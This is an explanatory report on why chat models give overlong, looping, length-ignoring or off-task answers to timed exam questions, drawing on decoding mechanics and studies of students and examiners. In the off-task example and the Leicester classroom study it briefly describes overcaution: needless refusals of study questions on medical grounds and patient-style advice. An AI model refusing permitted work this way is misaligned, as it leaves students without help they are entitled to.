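# Long answers, ignored length instructions and repetition loops when chat models answer timed exam questions

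## How a chat model writes an answer and what a timed exam requires

A chat model is a program that replies in writing to whatever a person types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Some students consult chat models during exams, researchers submit the models' answers to examiners alongside students' scripts, and developers use exam questions to compare models. In each case an answer can fail even if its facts are right, because it may run far past what the question needs, ignore a stated word limit, repeat one passage over and over, or address a different question. These faults do the most harm when time is short, and they come partly from the way the models produce text.

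### Writing one token at a time

A chat model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model processes the question and its answer so far, then computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A procedure called decoding picks one token to add to the answer, and the process repeats.

The simplest procedure is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Most chat services add some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *z* is the model's raw score for the token and *T* is the temperature. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they have about 78%, 20% and 2%, and as the temperature falls towards 0 the leading candidate's probability approaches 100%, which is equivalent to greedy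 decoding. At any temperature above 0, the same question can get answers of different lengths. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to each of a set of school maths problems. On average, an answer's length differed by about 35 tokens from the median length of the other nine.

The vocabulary includes a stop token, and the answer ends when decoding picks it. At every step, decoding chooses between the stop token and all the other tokens. If the stop token has a probability of 40% after a complete exam answer and "However" has 45%, greedy decoding will always pick "However", and the answer will continue with a new sentence.

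Software outside the model can also end an answer. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the documentation for developers who build on Claude, lists the reasons an answer can stop: a natural end, a token limit set by the developer, a full context window (the most text the model can handle at once), a stop phrase chosen by the developer, a refusal, or a pause to use a tool. For a plain exam answer, the natural end and the token limit matter most. The token limit cuts the text off, sometimes mid-sentence, without making the answer more concise. Anthropic advises developers to add a notice telling the reader that the answer is incomplete.

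Models learn where answers usually end. Pretraining, the first stage, only teaches a model to predict text, so a pretrained model might well continue an exam question with another exam question. Post-training turns it into a chat model, using example conversations and people's judgements of which answer is better, often through a reward model that scores answers automatically. Post-training can also teach the model to write answers that are too long, because people and reward models often favour longer ones. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) starts from this concern.

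Many current models are reasoning models, which produce a reasoning trace (their working) before the visible answer. The trace consists of ordinary tokens and takes time to generate, but many services hide or collapse it, so the student mostly experiences it as a wait. If the model reaches its token limit during the trace, no visible answer appears. This happens often enough that *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has a rule excluding such cases from the firm's reported error rates.

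### No clock and no word counter

Nothing in this cycle measures time. The prompt may include the current time, and the model's training text has plenty about how long people take to do things. But Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model has no access to its own speed or to the seconds that have passed since it began. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home graphics card, with no difference in the text.

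Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate, in seconds, how long they would take on each of 68 tasks, and then timed them. The median estimate was 6.1 times too high for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too high for GPT-4o. Two small open models guessed too low, and their guesses had no significant relation to the real durations. For eleven pairs of tasks in which the harder-sounding task was quicker, GPT-5 got the order right twice. These models are old now, but newer models also lack information about the time unless the software around them supplies it.

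*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) concludes, more favorably, that models can relate a number of tokens to clock time, some better than others. This seems compatible with Garikaparthi's results, since a rough conversion from tokens to seconds is still a guess. Some models do make good use of updates on the time remaining, though in an exam the student would have to type them. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), a study of negotiations against a deadline, GPT-4.1 closed 44.7% of its deals in the control condition and 72.0% when it received such updates.

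The model also keeps no running total of words as it writes. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) has the model print a numbered marker before each word, counting down from the target to zero, so that the count is in the text where the model can read it. Someone then has to remove the markers before submitting the answer.

A chat model has no counter, but its internal state does carry some information about length. Merzouk and colleagues trained a probe, a single linear layer, to read a model's internal state in mid-answer and predict how many tokens remained. On the school maths problems with Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was off by 37 tokens on average, while the best single guess for every position was off by 70. Pushing the internal state along the direction the probe had found made answers longer or shorter, so the signal has some effect on the writing.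 *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found internal units that encode length partly independently of meaning. An error of 37 tokens is about 28 words, which might be accurate enough for "a short paragraph" but not for "exactly 50 words", though the model may get more out of the signal than the probe does. Merzouk and colleagues also left out every answer that failed to stop by itself, so their result doesn't cover the worst cases.

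### Three exam settings

Research on these faults uses exams in three ways, and a long answer costs something different in each.

A student may consult a model during a timed exam, with or without permission. The clock keeps running while the student reads the answer, so every unnecessary sentence leaves less time for other questions.

Researchers may instead have a model answer the exam paper and mix its script in with students' scripts for examiners to mark. The model does not have to ration its words as the students did. Its extra text may gain marks if the examiner finds a creditable point in it, or lose marks for irrelevance.

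Developers may also use exam questions as a benchmark, with software checking the final answers. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) used problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest, and collected 20 responses per problem from each model at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. No student is waiting for these answers, and a token limit replaces the time limit. The experimenters also choose the temperature, whereas a student usually gets the service's setting. Pipis and colleagues note that most providers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, so a result at temperature 0 may describe a setting that few students use.

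### The four faults

Take an invented biology question: "Explain how the kidneys respond when a person is dehydrated. (5 marks)" A sufficient answer might be:

> Dehydration lowers the water potential of the blood. Receptors in the hypothalamus detect this, and the pituitary gland releases more ADH. ADH makes the collecting ducts more permeable to water, so more water passes back into the blood, leaving a smaller volume of more concentrated urine.

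The answer above is 48 words long. Excess length is anything beyond the shortest answer that would suffice. A model would produce it by adding a description of kidney anatomy, a table of hormones, advice on drinking water and a summary to those three sentences. Borisov and colleagues measure the excess in characters, as the length of the response minus the length of a "minimal sufficient answer", with a minimum of zero. Their minimal answer is the shortest one that people still judge correct, clear and sufficient. It is easy to identify for their own prompts, where it might be "Paris" or one line of code. For a five-mark explanation, it depends on the mark scheme, and two teachers could reasonably trim the answer above to different lengths.

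A length instruction is any request about length. It can be vague ("be brief"), a cap ("at most 80 words") or a target ("exactly 80 words"). If the biology question adds "in at most 80 words" and the model returns 130 words, it has failed to follow the instruction, even if every word is relevant. An answer can also obey the cap and still be padded, for example if it has 75 words and 27 of them are unnecessary.

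A loop is output in which the same passage recurs many times without progress. The kidney answer might begin well and then continue, "ADH makes the collecting ducts more permeable, so more water returns to the blood. Because more water returns to the blood, ADH makes the collecting ducts more permeable, so more water returns to the blood", and so on until the limit. Loops continue partly because each repetition tends to make the next more probable. Pipis and colleagues count a response as a loop if some sequence of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. That threshold is sensible for long reasoning traces, but it would miss an exam answer that repeated itself four times, which would still annoy the reader.

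An off-task answer does not address the exam question. For example, a model asked about the kidneys might write, "I can't give medical advice. If you feel dehydrated, drink water and speak to a doctor." The model has refused needlessly and answered a question about first aid instead, so the answer earns no marks even if the advice is sound.

### The time budget for a five-mark question

A 120-minute exam with 100 marks allows 1.2 minutes per mark, so a five-mark question gets 6 minutes. Suppose a student has those 6 minutes to consult a model, read what it writes and copy an answer by hand.

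Reading speed is the best-measured part. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most between 175 and 300. At about 240 words a minute, a 400-word answer takes 100 seconds to read and an 80-word one takes 20. At 175 words a minute, the 400-word answer takes 137 seconds, and people reading English as a second language are slower on average. A student could scan the text for key terms much faster, but would be more likely to miss a mistake.

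The wait depends heavily on how much the model reasons first. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model took 5.9 seconds to begin its visible answer at the default effort setting, 36.7 seconds at the high setting and 200 seconds, more than half the time budget, at the maximum. OpenAI released the model in September 2026 and has since replaced it. The firm's page *Claude Opus 5* gives a range of 2.8 to 22.9 seconds for that model. These averages include prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and tasks with many steps, so the answer to a short exam question may well start sooner.

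Once the visible answer starts, the model's speed hardly matters unless it gets stuck in a loop. Artificial Analysis reported a speed of about 54 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra. By the rule of thumb that four tokens make three English words, that is about 400 words in 10 seconds, roughly ten times faster than people typically read. At that speed, a loop that ran to a limit of 4,096 tokens, a value in Anthropic's sample code, would take 76 seconds. If the loop happened inside a hidden trace, the student would see only a longer wait.

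Copying an answer by hand is the slow part. In *Identifying the factors that contribute to hand writing problems* (Franzsen and Stewart, 2014), 300 South African students copied a 114-word textbook passage at an average of 22.85 words a minute. At that rate, copying 80 words takes three and a half minutes.

| Seconds | 80-word answer, all copied | 400-word answer, 80 words copied | 400-word answer, all copied |
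|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (default effort) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reading | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Copying by hand | 210 | 210 | 1,050 |
| Total | 236 | 316 | 1,156 |
| Left from 360 | 124 | 44 | none (796 over) |

The middle column is probably the most realistic, since few students would copy out 400 words for five marks. It leaves 44 seconds to type the question into the model, choose which 80 words to keep and check that they are true. At the high effort setting, only 13 seconds are left. If the student can paste the text into a typed exam, copying takes almost no time and the totals fall to 26 seconds for the short answer and 106 for the long one. The examiner then has to read the extra text unless the student cuts it.

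Handwriting speed also limits the students whose scripts are compared with a model's. A student who writes 22.85 words a minute without pausing to think would produce 137 words in six minutes. The fastest writer in Franzsen and Stewart's sample, at 34.1 words a minute, would produce 205. A 400-word answer to a five-mark question is about twice as long as that student could have written.

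## Observations of students using chat models under time pressure

The time budget for the five-mark question assumes that the student reads every word. Researchers have watched and logged students using chat models in class, in quizzes and in exams, mostly with models from 2023 to 2025, and many of those students had little patience with long answers. There is much less direct evidence of how the extra length hurt them, and most of it comes from tutoring.

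### Complaints about length in class

The clearest complaints come from a UK medical school. Taylor, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Classroom*, observed 45 second-year students at the University of Leicester during seven two-hour sessions between January and March 2024. For this ethnography, they took notes in the room while the students worked, collected 114 screenshots of ChatGPT conversations and held focus groups with 35 of the students. In each session, groups of up to eight worked through a digital workbook of questions about clinical cases. This was classwork, not an exam, but the students had a reason to hurry because they could leave once a tutor had reviewed their answers.

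Most of the students used ChatGPT-3.5, which they already knew. They often said its answers were too long and too slow, and many typed instructions such as "be brief". One student complained that "you cannot really like ask ChatGPT to stop typing". ChatGPT displays an answer while generating it, so a long answer from a slow model also meant a long wait. The wait matters less with today's faster models.

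Students liked lecture slides best for getting through the workbook, because the slides often gave the answer fastest. Many found ChatGPT quicker than searching the web, but groups that worked well together tended to find it slower than talking to each other.

Students also seldom included details of the case, probably because typing them would have taken longer. ChatGPT often replied as if to a patient, with generic information or advice to consult a doctor, which was off-task for a medical student's workbook. Stating the level of study, or adding "from a UK point of view", made the answers more relevant. The researchers also wrote a prompt that set the context and told ChatGPT to act as a tutor. It improved relevance too, but most students didn't use it.

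Taylor and colleagues didn't count the words in the answers, time the waits or report how many students asked for brevity. Finding out whether "be brief" works takes controlled tests of length instructions. Two of the researchers were the students' tutors and had expected to see superficial use, which may have influenced what they noticed.

Similar complaints go back to ChatGPT's first year. *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (Theophilou, Koyutürk and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop where 21 high-school students in Palermo spent about 20 minutes trying to make ChatGPT teach them about democracy in brief explanations without long bulleted lists. Four complained that it repeated its responses, and one wanted it to "briefly answer the questions". The repetition seems to have occurred across separate replies, so it probably wasn't a loop. In *Generative AI in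 K-12 Education* (2025), some school students found AI feedback on their writing so long and repetitive that they struggled to see what to improve, and a teacher asked for it to be "much shorter". In *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026), several users of a programming tutor said that slow responses interrupted their learning, though they otherwise liked the tutor.

### Exams that allowed chat models

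Joyner, Beda and colleagues (2024), in *When Chatting Isn't Cheating*, studied two online graduate computing courses at Georgia Tech whose exams let students use any website. Each question had five options, and students earned marks for every option they judged correctly. The exams therefore required 150 true-or-false decisions in two hours or 110 in 90 minutes, which left just under 50 seconds per decision.

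Proctoring software, which monitors remote exams, logged the sites students opened and recorded their screens. In the summer and autumn of 2023, between 6.4% and 33.9% of students opened an AI site, depending on the exam. Those figures probably overstate AI use, since 6 of the 20 recordings the researchers watched in full contained no real use of AI. Average grades were about the same with and without AI.

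Eight of the 20 students used ChatGPT throughout the exam. Two of the eight had started very close to the deadline and told ChatGPT to return only "true" or "false" for each statement. A one-word answer takes almost no time to read, but it leaves out the reasoning that might help a student notice a mistake. One of the two scored 13% below the class average and the other 3% above it, but two scores are too few to tell whether asking for one-word answers helped.

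Another student uploaded the course textbook to ChatGPT and got two replies that Joyner and colleagues call lengthy and indefinite. The student then went back to the textbook and course notes for the rest of the exam. In a different session, ChatGPT tried to answer questions that the student had not given it. Getting the questions into ChatGPT also took time because the software blocked copying. Students got round this by, for example, photographing the questions and converting the pictures to text.

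Islam and Roelleke noticed that some students under pressure stopped prompting and wrote the answer themselves. *Assessment Design in the GenAI Era* (2026) describes their UK database course, which had about 270 undergraduates. Some questions in the 2025/26 online exam required students to consult an AI tool or a website, and each answer had three parts. In X1, students pasted an extract from the tool's answer, with a screenshot. In X2, they wrote their own answer and explained how it differed. In X3, they reflected on the process and rated the tool's answer. The practice exam capped the parts at 100, 200 and 100 words.

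When time was tight, stronger students often wrote in their own words instead of prompting the AI again to get its answer into the required form. Islam and Roelleke suggest that after a certain point another prompt takes more time than it saves. This is plausible but rests on staff observation, with no log of prompts or time spent. The link between being a stronger student and writing in one's own words may also be partly circular, because the marking scheme rewarded students for revising the AI's answer, so those who wrote for themselves were more likely to look strong.

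The same course gives some evidence that students copy the length of AI answers. In the earlier coursework, students often handed in overly long answers that resembled the AI's, and the word limits reduced this. But with a limit on the extract, the student still has to read a long answer and choose the best 100 words. In the practice exam, 25 students made 50 attempts at the three-part format. Only 22 attempts were complete, and 11 contained little beyond the AI extract. Lack of time could explain this, but so could lack of interest in a practice paper.

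Students also save time by copying answers. *Relying on LLMs* (2026) includes chat logs from five computer science students who used models to solve course quizzes. Four of them admitted that near a deadline they copied the answers and didn't look at them again after submitting. With enough time, all five preferred to follow the reasoning. Self-reports from five students are weak evidence, but a student who copies a long answer without reading it loses little time to its length, while the marker still has to read it.

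### Time and prompts per question

The most detailed count of prompts comes from a Hungarian study, *The impact of ChatGPT on student performance in higher education* (2024), in which Mike, Karsai and colleagues gave an open-book test to 304 students of law, business informatics, or media and communication. One group could use ChatGPT, and a control group used traditional methods such as Google. Each test had 30 questions in short formats such as true/false, multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank. A browser extension recorded 1,518 prompts from the 70 students it observed using ChatGPT, half of whom sent between 10 and 32 prompts each. Students spent an average of 32 seconds on each prompt, including writing it, reading the answer and regenerating the answer if necessary.

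At the average reading speed Brysbaert reports, students could read only about 130 words in those 32 seconds, even if typing and waiting took no time. Either ChatGPT's answers were fairly short, which is possible for questions like these, or the students skimmed them. Mike and colleagues don't report the answer lengths needed to tell which.

Access to ChatGPT did not improve scores in any subject, but it saved time in one. After allowing for differences between the groups, business informatics students with access finished nearly six minutes sooner. Law students showed no significant saving, but only 19% of those with access used ChatGPT, compared with 65% in business informatics.

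*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for maths problems. After ChatGPT's release, response times in unproctored assessments fell by 11.6% on word problems, which a chatbot can easily answer, relative to problems based on graphs. They didn't change in proctored assessments. The study infers AI use from this contrast rather than observing it directly. If the inference is right, getting an answer from a chatbot is usually quicker than working the problem out, and unnecessary text reduces the time saved but doesn't eliminate it.

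Conversations take longer when students want help with a problem and not just its answer. For *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), Zheng, Hao and colleagues replaced the human peers in university study sessions with ChatGPT-4 for 30 minutes in autumn 2023, while students worked on quizzes in subjects such as maths, chemistry and economics. They analysed 315 conversations, each about one quiz problem, with 182 students. Conversations lasted 180 seconds on average from the first prompt to the last reply, and students then took an average of 123 seconds more to submit an answer. The standard deviation for conversation length was 279 seconds, so a few very long conversations probably raised the average.

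In 47 (15%) of the conversations that Zheng and colleagues classified, ChatGPT was correct but did not address the student's question. The student got the quiz problem right in 7 of those 47, compared with 100 of the 212 conversations in which the replies were both correct and relevant. Zheng and colleagues report irrelevant replies in 32.7% of conversations, but this overstates the problem of off-task answers because their scheme counts every factually wrong reply as irrelevant.

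Off-task replies may well have lowered these students' marks, but the students sometimes caused those replies. One asked whether L'Hôpital's rule, a method for finding limits, would work on "this" without saying what "this" was. A student who leaves out the problem may also already understand it less well. GPT-4o assigned the labels, which matched human labels in more than 85% of the cases the researchers checked.

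*Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* reports the most controlled exam experiment, run in a graduate course on time series at Georgia Tech in spring 2025. Of the 112 students, 53 could use AI tools in the first midterm only and 59 in the second only, so each exam had a comparison group. Students chose their own tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini. Three coders watched the screen recordings and sorted the time spent on each question into one of four bands, from under 10 seconds to over 3 minutes. They also noted whether the student had typed the question word for word, reworded it, asked about the general concept or asked for clarification. The bands cover everything the student did on a question, so they don't show how long the student spent reading the AI's answer.

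Students may have spent longer entering a question than reading the reply. *Generative AI Tools in Exams* (Serban et al.) reproduces the exam rules, which banned copying and pasting. The opening question of the first midterm is nearly 80 words long with its four options, and a student who wanted the AI to judge all four had to type them in.

The group with AI access had a significantly higher median score in the second midterm but not in the first. The paper claims that access also raised the upper and lower quartiles in the second midterm, but this contradicts its own table, where the confidence interval for the lower quartile is 61.9 to 71.4 with AI and 64.0 to 75.0 without. Frequent or prolonged use of AI did not predict better scores in any of the statistical models, though there is no way to tell how much of their time with the tools students spent reading.

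| Study | Time | Prompts | Length of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | No data | 114 screenshots; many requests for brevity | Complaints only |
| Joyner and colleagues | Exam length only | Descriptions from 20 recordings | Two lengthy replies; two students asked for one word |
| Islam and Roelleke | Staff impressions | Screenshots, but no counts | No data; word limits on students' text |
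| Mike and colleagues | 32 seconds per prompt | 1,518 from 70 students | No data |
| Zheng and colleagues | 180 seconds per conversation | Type of question and similarity to the quiz text | No data |
| *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* | Four bands per question | Four kinds of prompt | No data |

No published study appears to have logged the length of a model's answers during a timed exam. The Georgia Tech screen recordings could have provided this data because they captured the answers, but the researchers were looking for other things. Joyner and colleagues mention that their recordings expire six months after the exam deadline.

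### What extra length costs a reader

*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) estimates that people would read human texts and versions rewritten by language models at about the same speed, taking 230 milliseconds per word for the human texts and 233 for the rewritten ones. At either speed, an extra 100 words would take about 23 seconds to read, nearly half the time that Joyner and colleagues' students had for each true-or-false decision.

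A long answer might also be harder to understand. The best data on this come from *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 16,851 exchanges between 203 users and an AI tutor that ran on GPT-4o mini. The students were taking an undergraduate AI course in 2024–25 and used the tutor for programming assignments, without an exam time limit. The researchers picked out 1,718 points at which a student was still confused after an answer, and compared the length of the tutor's next answer with what the student wrote after it. These next answers averaged 442 words, nearly two minutes of reading.

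Sharmin and colleagues judged that students showed understanding if they wrote something like "got it", or moved to a new topic without further signs of confusion. Students showed renewed confusion if they repeated or rephrased the question, or made the same error again. Another language model, Gemma 4, applied both labels and agreed closely with human annotators on each.

Each extra 100 words in an answer was associated with about 20% lower odds of observed understanding and 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the changes in probability are smaller than these percentages suggest. Students showed understanding 11.7% of the time overall, and 20% lower odds would reduce that to about 9.6%. Similarly, 10% higher odds would raise renewed confusion from 25.8% to about 27.7%. The differences are larger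 between very short and very long answers. Students showed understanding after 16.2% of the answers in the shortest quarter but only 6.1% of those in the longest, while renewed confusion rose from 20.8% in the shortest quarter to 30.1% in the longest.

This is a correlation, and harder questions could produce it even if length does no harm. Suppose one student asks what a line of code does and gets 200 words, while another asks why a whole search algorithm fails and gets 600. The second student is more likely to stay confused even if the 600 words are as clear and concise as possible. The statistical model accounted for whether an answer contained examples or encouragement, and for repeated observations of the same student, but not for how hard the problem was. The measure of understanding is also imprecise, because a student who changes the subject may have given up. Sharmin and colleagues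 call for an experiment that randomly assigns short and long answers to the same questions, which would separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

The content of the extra words matters too. In the same data, answers with an analogy, a comparison or a worked example had about twice the odds of observed understanding as other answers of the same length, though only 5% of answers contained one. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, found that length by itself was not consistently associated with greater difficulty. Among hard-to-read answers about finance, longer ones were associated with less predicted misunderstanding, perhaps because they explained terms that the shorter ones left unexplained. A student with six minutes could spend longer working out 50 dense words than reading 100 plain ones.

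## Exam papers answered by models and marked beside students' answers

Examiners also have to decide whether unnecessary text deserves any marks. In the most careful studies that mix models' scripts with students', examiners don't know that any of the scripts came from a model, so they mark them all as they normally would.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mock bar exam in Thailand in which 42 law students and practitioners and eight models answered three essay questions on civil and commercial law. The human candidates wrote longhand for up to three hours, without electronic aids. The researchers told each model to write in the style of a handwritten student answer and ran it once per question at temperature 0. They then copied the models' answers into the same booklets, shuffled the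 booklets and did not tell the three examiners about the models.

The models averaged 13.1 marks out of 30 and the human candidates 12.0, a small gap given the wide spread within each group. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded, each scored 20, one mark below the best human candidate. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8. Of the 42 human candidates, 15 reached the conventional pass mark of 15. According to the paper's text, two models passed, but its table shows three.

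### How the clock distorts the comparison

Time limits make results like these hard to interpret. Suppose a student writes 48 words on the kidney question and a model writes 400. The student may have judged that 48 words were enough, or may have known more but had to move on. The model could write 400 words without running short of time for other questions. In *Can I Do Better Than AI*, a comparison of coursework essays, ChatGPT produced a 3,260-word literature review in 15 minutes, while a third-year medical student needed about 452 minutes for 3,044 words. If examiners give the longer exam answer more marks, some of the difference may come from time pressure rather than knowledge.

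Among human writers, longer essays tend to get higher marks. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), which compares human and AI marks for the same essays, the correlation between an essay's length and its human mark ranged from 0.58 to 0.80 depending on the question. This doesn't prove that markers reward padding, because people with more to say write more. AI markers' scores were much less sensitive to length. In a group of essays with mismatched marks, the 24 that the AI markers scored too low had a median length of 674 words, compared with 340 for the whole sample. A long script may therefore do better with a human examiner than with an AI one.

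The Thai candidates had an hour per question, so handwriting speed probably held few of them back. It would matter far more in an exam that allowed six minutes for a five-mark question. The confound mostly disappears if an exam combines a tight word limit with plenty of time, because neither the student nor the model may exceed the limit.

### Exam studies from 2023

An experiment at the University of Reading came close to that arrangement. In summer 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted 63 exam entries written by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented psychology students, as reported in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024). Markers flagged four of the 63 for any kind of misconduct, so 94% went undetected. Three of the five exams required four answers of up to 200 words each in two and a half hours, and the other two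 required a 1,500-word essay in eight hours. Students took all five at home and could use books and the internet. Copying out four short answers of the maximum length, 800 words in total, would take about 35 minutes by hand at the average speed Franzsen and Stewart measured. These students could also type, so the word limit probably restricted them more than the time limit did.

GPT-4 missed the word limits for both short answers and essays. When the researchers asked for a short answer of 200 words, it tended to write too many, so they asked for 160. Its essays were too short, so they asked for 2,000 words and typed "Please continue your response" if an essay was still much too short. Because of these adjustments, markers saw answers of roughly the right length. A student who pasted in a short question with its real 200-word limit would have had to trim the answer.

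On average, GPT-4's grades were about half a degree class above the students'. They were lower than the students' in the one final-year module, but that module had only three GPT-4 essays. Since the same word limits applied to both, extra length probably explains little of GPT-4's advantage.

For *The model student*, Stribling, Xia and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer nine graduate biomedical science exams at the University of Florida, also in 2023. Most questions called for answers of a quarter to half a page. For seven of the exams, the instructors marked the scripts without knowing which were GPT-4's. GPT-4 matched or beat the student average in seven of the nine exams and beat every student in four, though each course had only two to eight students.

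The researchers compared three prompts. The Simple prompt gave hardly any instructions. The Expert prompt told GPT-4 to answer as an expert in the field and specified the format and length. If a question didn't state a length, the researchers estimated one from the blank space on the exam form. GPT-4 still wrote more than a student would, so they added a Short version, in which a follow-up message told it to cut each answer to about 65% of its original length. The paper's methods section describes the cut as "by 65%", which would leave only 35%.

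In five of the courses, the instructors met after marking to discuss the answers. They found GPT-4's answers about experimental data long and wordy, with correct but unrequested material, such as an explanation of a box plot.

Neither study reports average word counts for the models' answers, but one on economics does. Hultberg, Santandreu Calonge and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing and assessing four AI chatbots’ competence in economics*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMA 2 on 60 multiple-choice questions from a standard American test and ten harder problems of their own. They compared the multiple-choice scores with published results for thousands of earlier students. LLaMA 2 is missing from the word counts because the app often cut its answers short.

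| Chatbot | Mean words, multiple choice | Correct out of 60 | Mean words, harder problems | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 140 | 40 | 398 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 171 | 59 | 351 | 6 |
| Bard | 273 | 42 | 320 | 0 |

A student taking the multiple-choice test only has to mark an option, while Bard's average answer would take more than a minute to read. That answer was also 60% longer than GPT-4's, although Bard got far fewer questions right. On the harder problems, the models' order by length reversed, and again the longest answers were not the most accurate. Ten problems are too few to establish a pattern, and all of these models are now obsolete.

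### Answer lengths in later studies

Length was less of a problem in *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected five answers from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, to each of the 33 questions in eight first-year exams at a British university. They copied the answers by hand into 40 exam scripts, which examiners marked along with those of 128 students. As far as the researchers know, no examiner was aware of the extra scripts when marking began. GPT-4o averaged 71.1 out of 100 and the students 69.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

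Before each question, the researchers told GPT-4o to respond as a mathematics student in a UK university exam, and to "Be precise, thorough and concise." They judged that the answers were routinely of an appropriate length, but didn't investigate how much the prompt contributed. The subject may also have helped, since a proof has a more obvious stopping point than an essay on gene regulation.

Multiple-choice questions allow a much stricter instruction. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) put 433 questions to four models in both Persian and English and asked for the option number only. All but 8 of the 3,464 responses gave a single identifiable choice. An option number leaves the student almost nothing to read, compared with the 140 to 273 words in the economics study, but it omits the explanation.

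Most of the word counts published in 2026 come from outside exams. Hunt and Di Miceli (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of 3 Large Language Models in Higher Education*, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for coursework essays of between 100 and 2,000 words. In February 2026, ChatGPT wrote 75% of the requested length on average, Copilot 77% and Gemini 93%. Two years earlier, ChatGPT and Copilot had averaged 97% and 101%, and Gemini 75%. These averages combine all the requested lengths, so they could hide answers that ran over the shortest limits. Controlled tests of word limits can separate answers that are too long from answers that are too short.

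### Whether extra length earned marks

Stribling and colleagues' Short prompt, used in three courses, comes closest to an experiment on this, because the instructors marked longer and shorter answers to the same questions. In cancer epidemiology, where GPT-4's other answers seemed especially wordy, the Short script scored 74.3% and the Simple and Expert scripts both scored 70.0%. In the other two courses, the Short script scored about 13% below the average of the longer ones. The instructor in one of those two knew which scripts were GPT-4's.

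With only one Short script per course, chance could explain all of these differences. The instructors' comments are more informative. The instructors noted missing details in several Short answers but not in the matching Expert answers. GPT-4 apparently shortened its answers by dropping facts, whereas a student in a hurry would be more likely to state the same facts in fewer words. A cleaner experiment would remove only the padding from an answer and have different examiners mark the two versions.

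Under a scheme that gives one mark per correct point, padding can't raise the mark and usually doesn't lower it. A 400-word answer to the kidney question can't earn more than five marks, and the 48-word answer might earn all five. The extra text helps only if it includes a point that the shorter answer missed. Hultberg and colleagues' scheme for the multiple-choice questions also has no penalty for length. It scores the conclusion and explanation together from 1 to 5, and gives 4 to a correct answer that "stops in the middle".

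An answer can lose many marks on the Thai scale for an omission. Marks depend on whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is, not on length. A correct conclusion with unusable reasoning earns at most 1 mark out of 10, while a wrong conclusion with good reasoning earns 2 to 4. All three examiners marked a sample of the answers, including three that reached the right conclusion without naming the deciding section of the law. One examiner gave these three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. A sentence naming that section might have earned five or more extra marks from the strict examiner.

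The strict examiner also marked everyone's answers to the first question, on which the models did worst compared with the human candidates, averaging 3.0 marks against 3.9. Answering it required distinguishing how partners manage a business among themselves from what they owe to outsiders. Models that cited the law on only one side of that distinction lost most of their marks, and writing more about that side would not have helped them.

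Studies of medical questions give mixed results on length, and none of them involved an exam mark scheme:

- In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, the specialists' answers had a median of 47 words and the four chatbots' medians ranged from about 98 to 240. Longer answers tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.36, but most of this effect came from differences among the specialists' own short answers.
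- In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a study of questions about recovery from back surgery, ChatGPT averaged 294 words, Gemini 445 and Claude 462. Experts who rated the answers blind gave longer ones slightly lower scores for quality and completeness. Length had no relation to accuracy.
- In *Comparative analysis of the performance of the large language models*, which tested four models on urology, the one with the shortest answers to general questions scored lowest, largely because it left out qualifying details. But the model with the highest score also wrote less than the two wordiest models.

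These results are compatible if extra words help an answer of about 50 words but stop helping somewhere before 450. Differences in the questions and raters could also explain the results.

Some researchers correct scores for length. A simple corrected score is *S* − *β*(*L* − *L*₀), where *S* is the raw score, *L* is the answer's length, *L*₀ is a reference length and *β* is the average rise in score per unit of length. If scores rise by 2 points per 100 words, an answer 150 words longer than the reference loses 3 points. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates *β* from a third of its open-ended cases. Its reference length is the median for the ten models it tests, which is 1,151 characters for one of its two sets of cases. The correction makes wordy and concise models easier to compare, but it deducts as much for a sentence that earns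 a mark as for an equally long one that repeats the question. It would also be a strange way to mark students, who would lose marks for a long answer even if every sentence was relevant.

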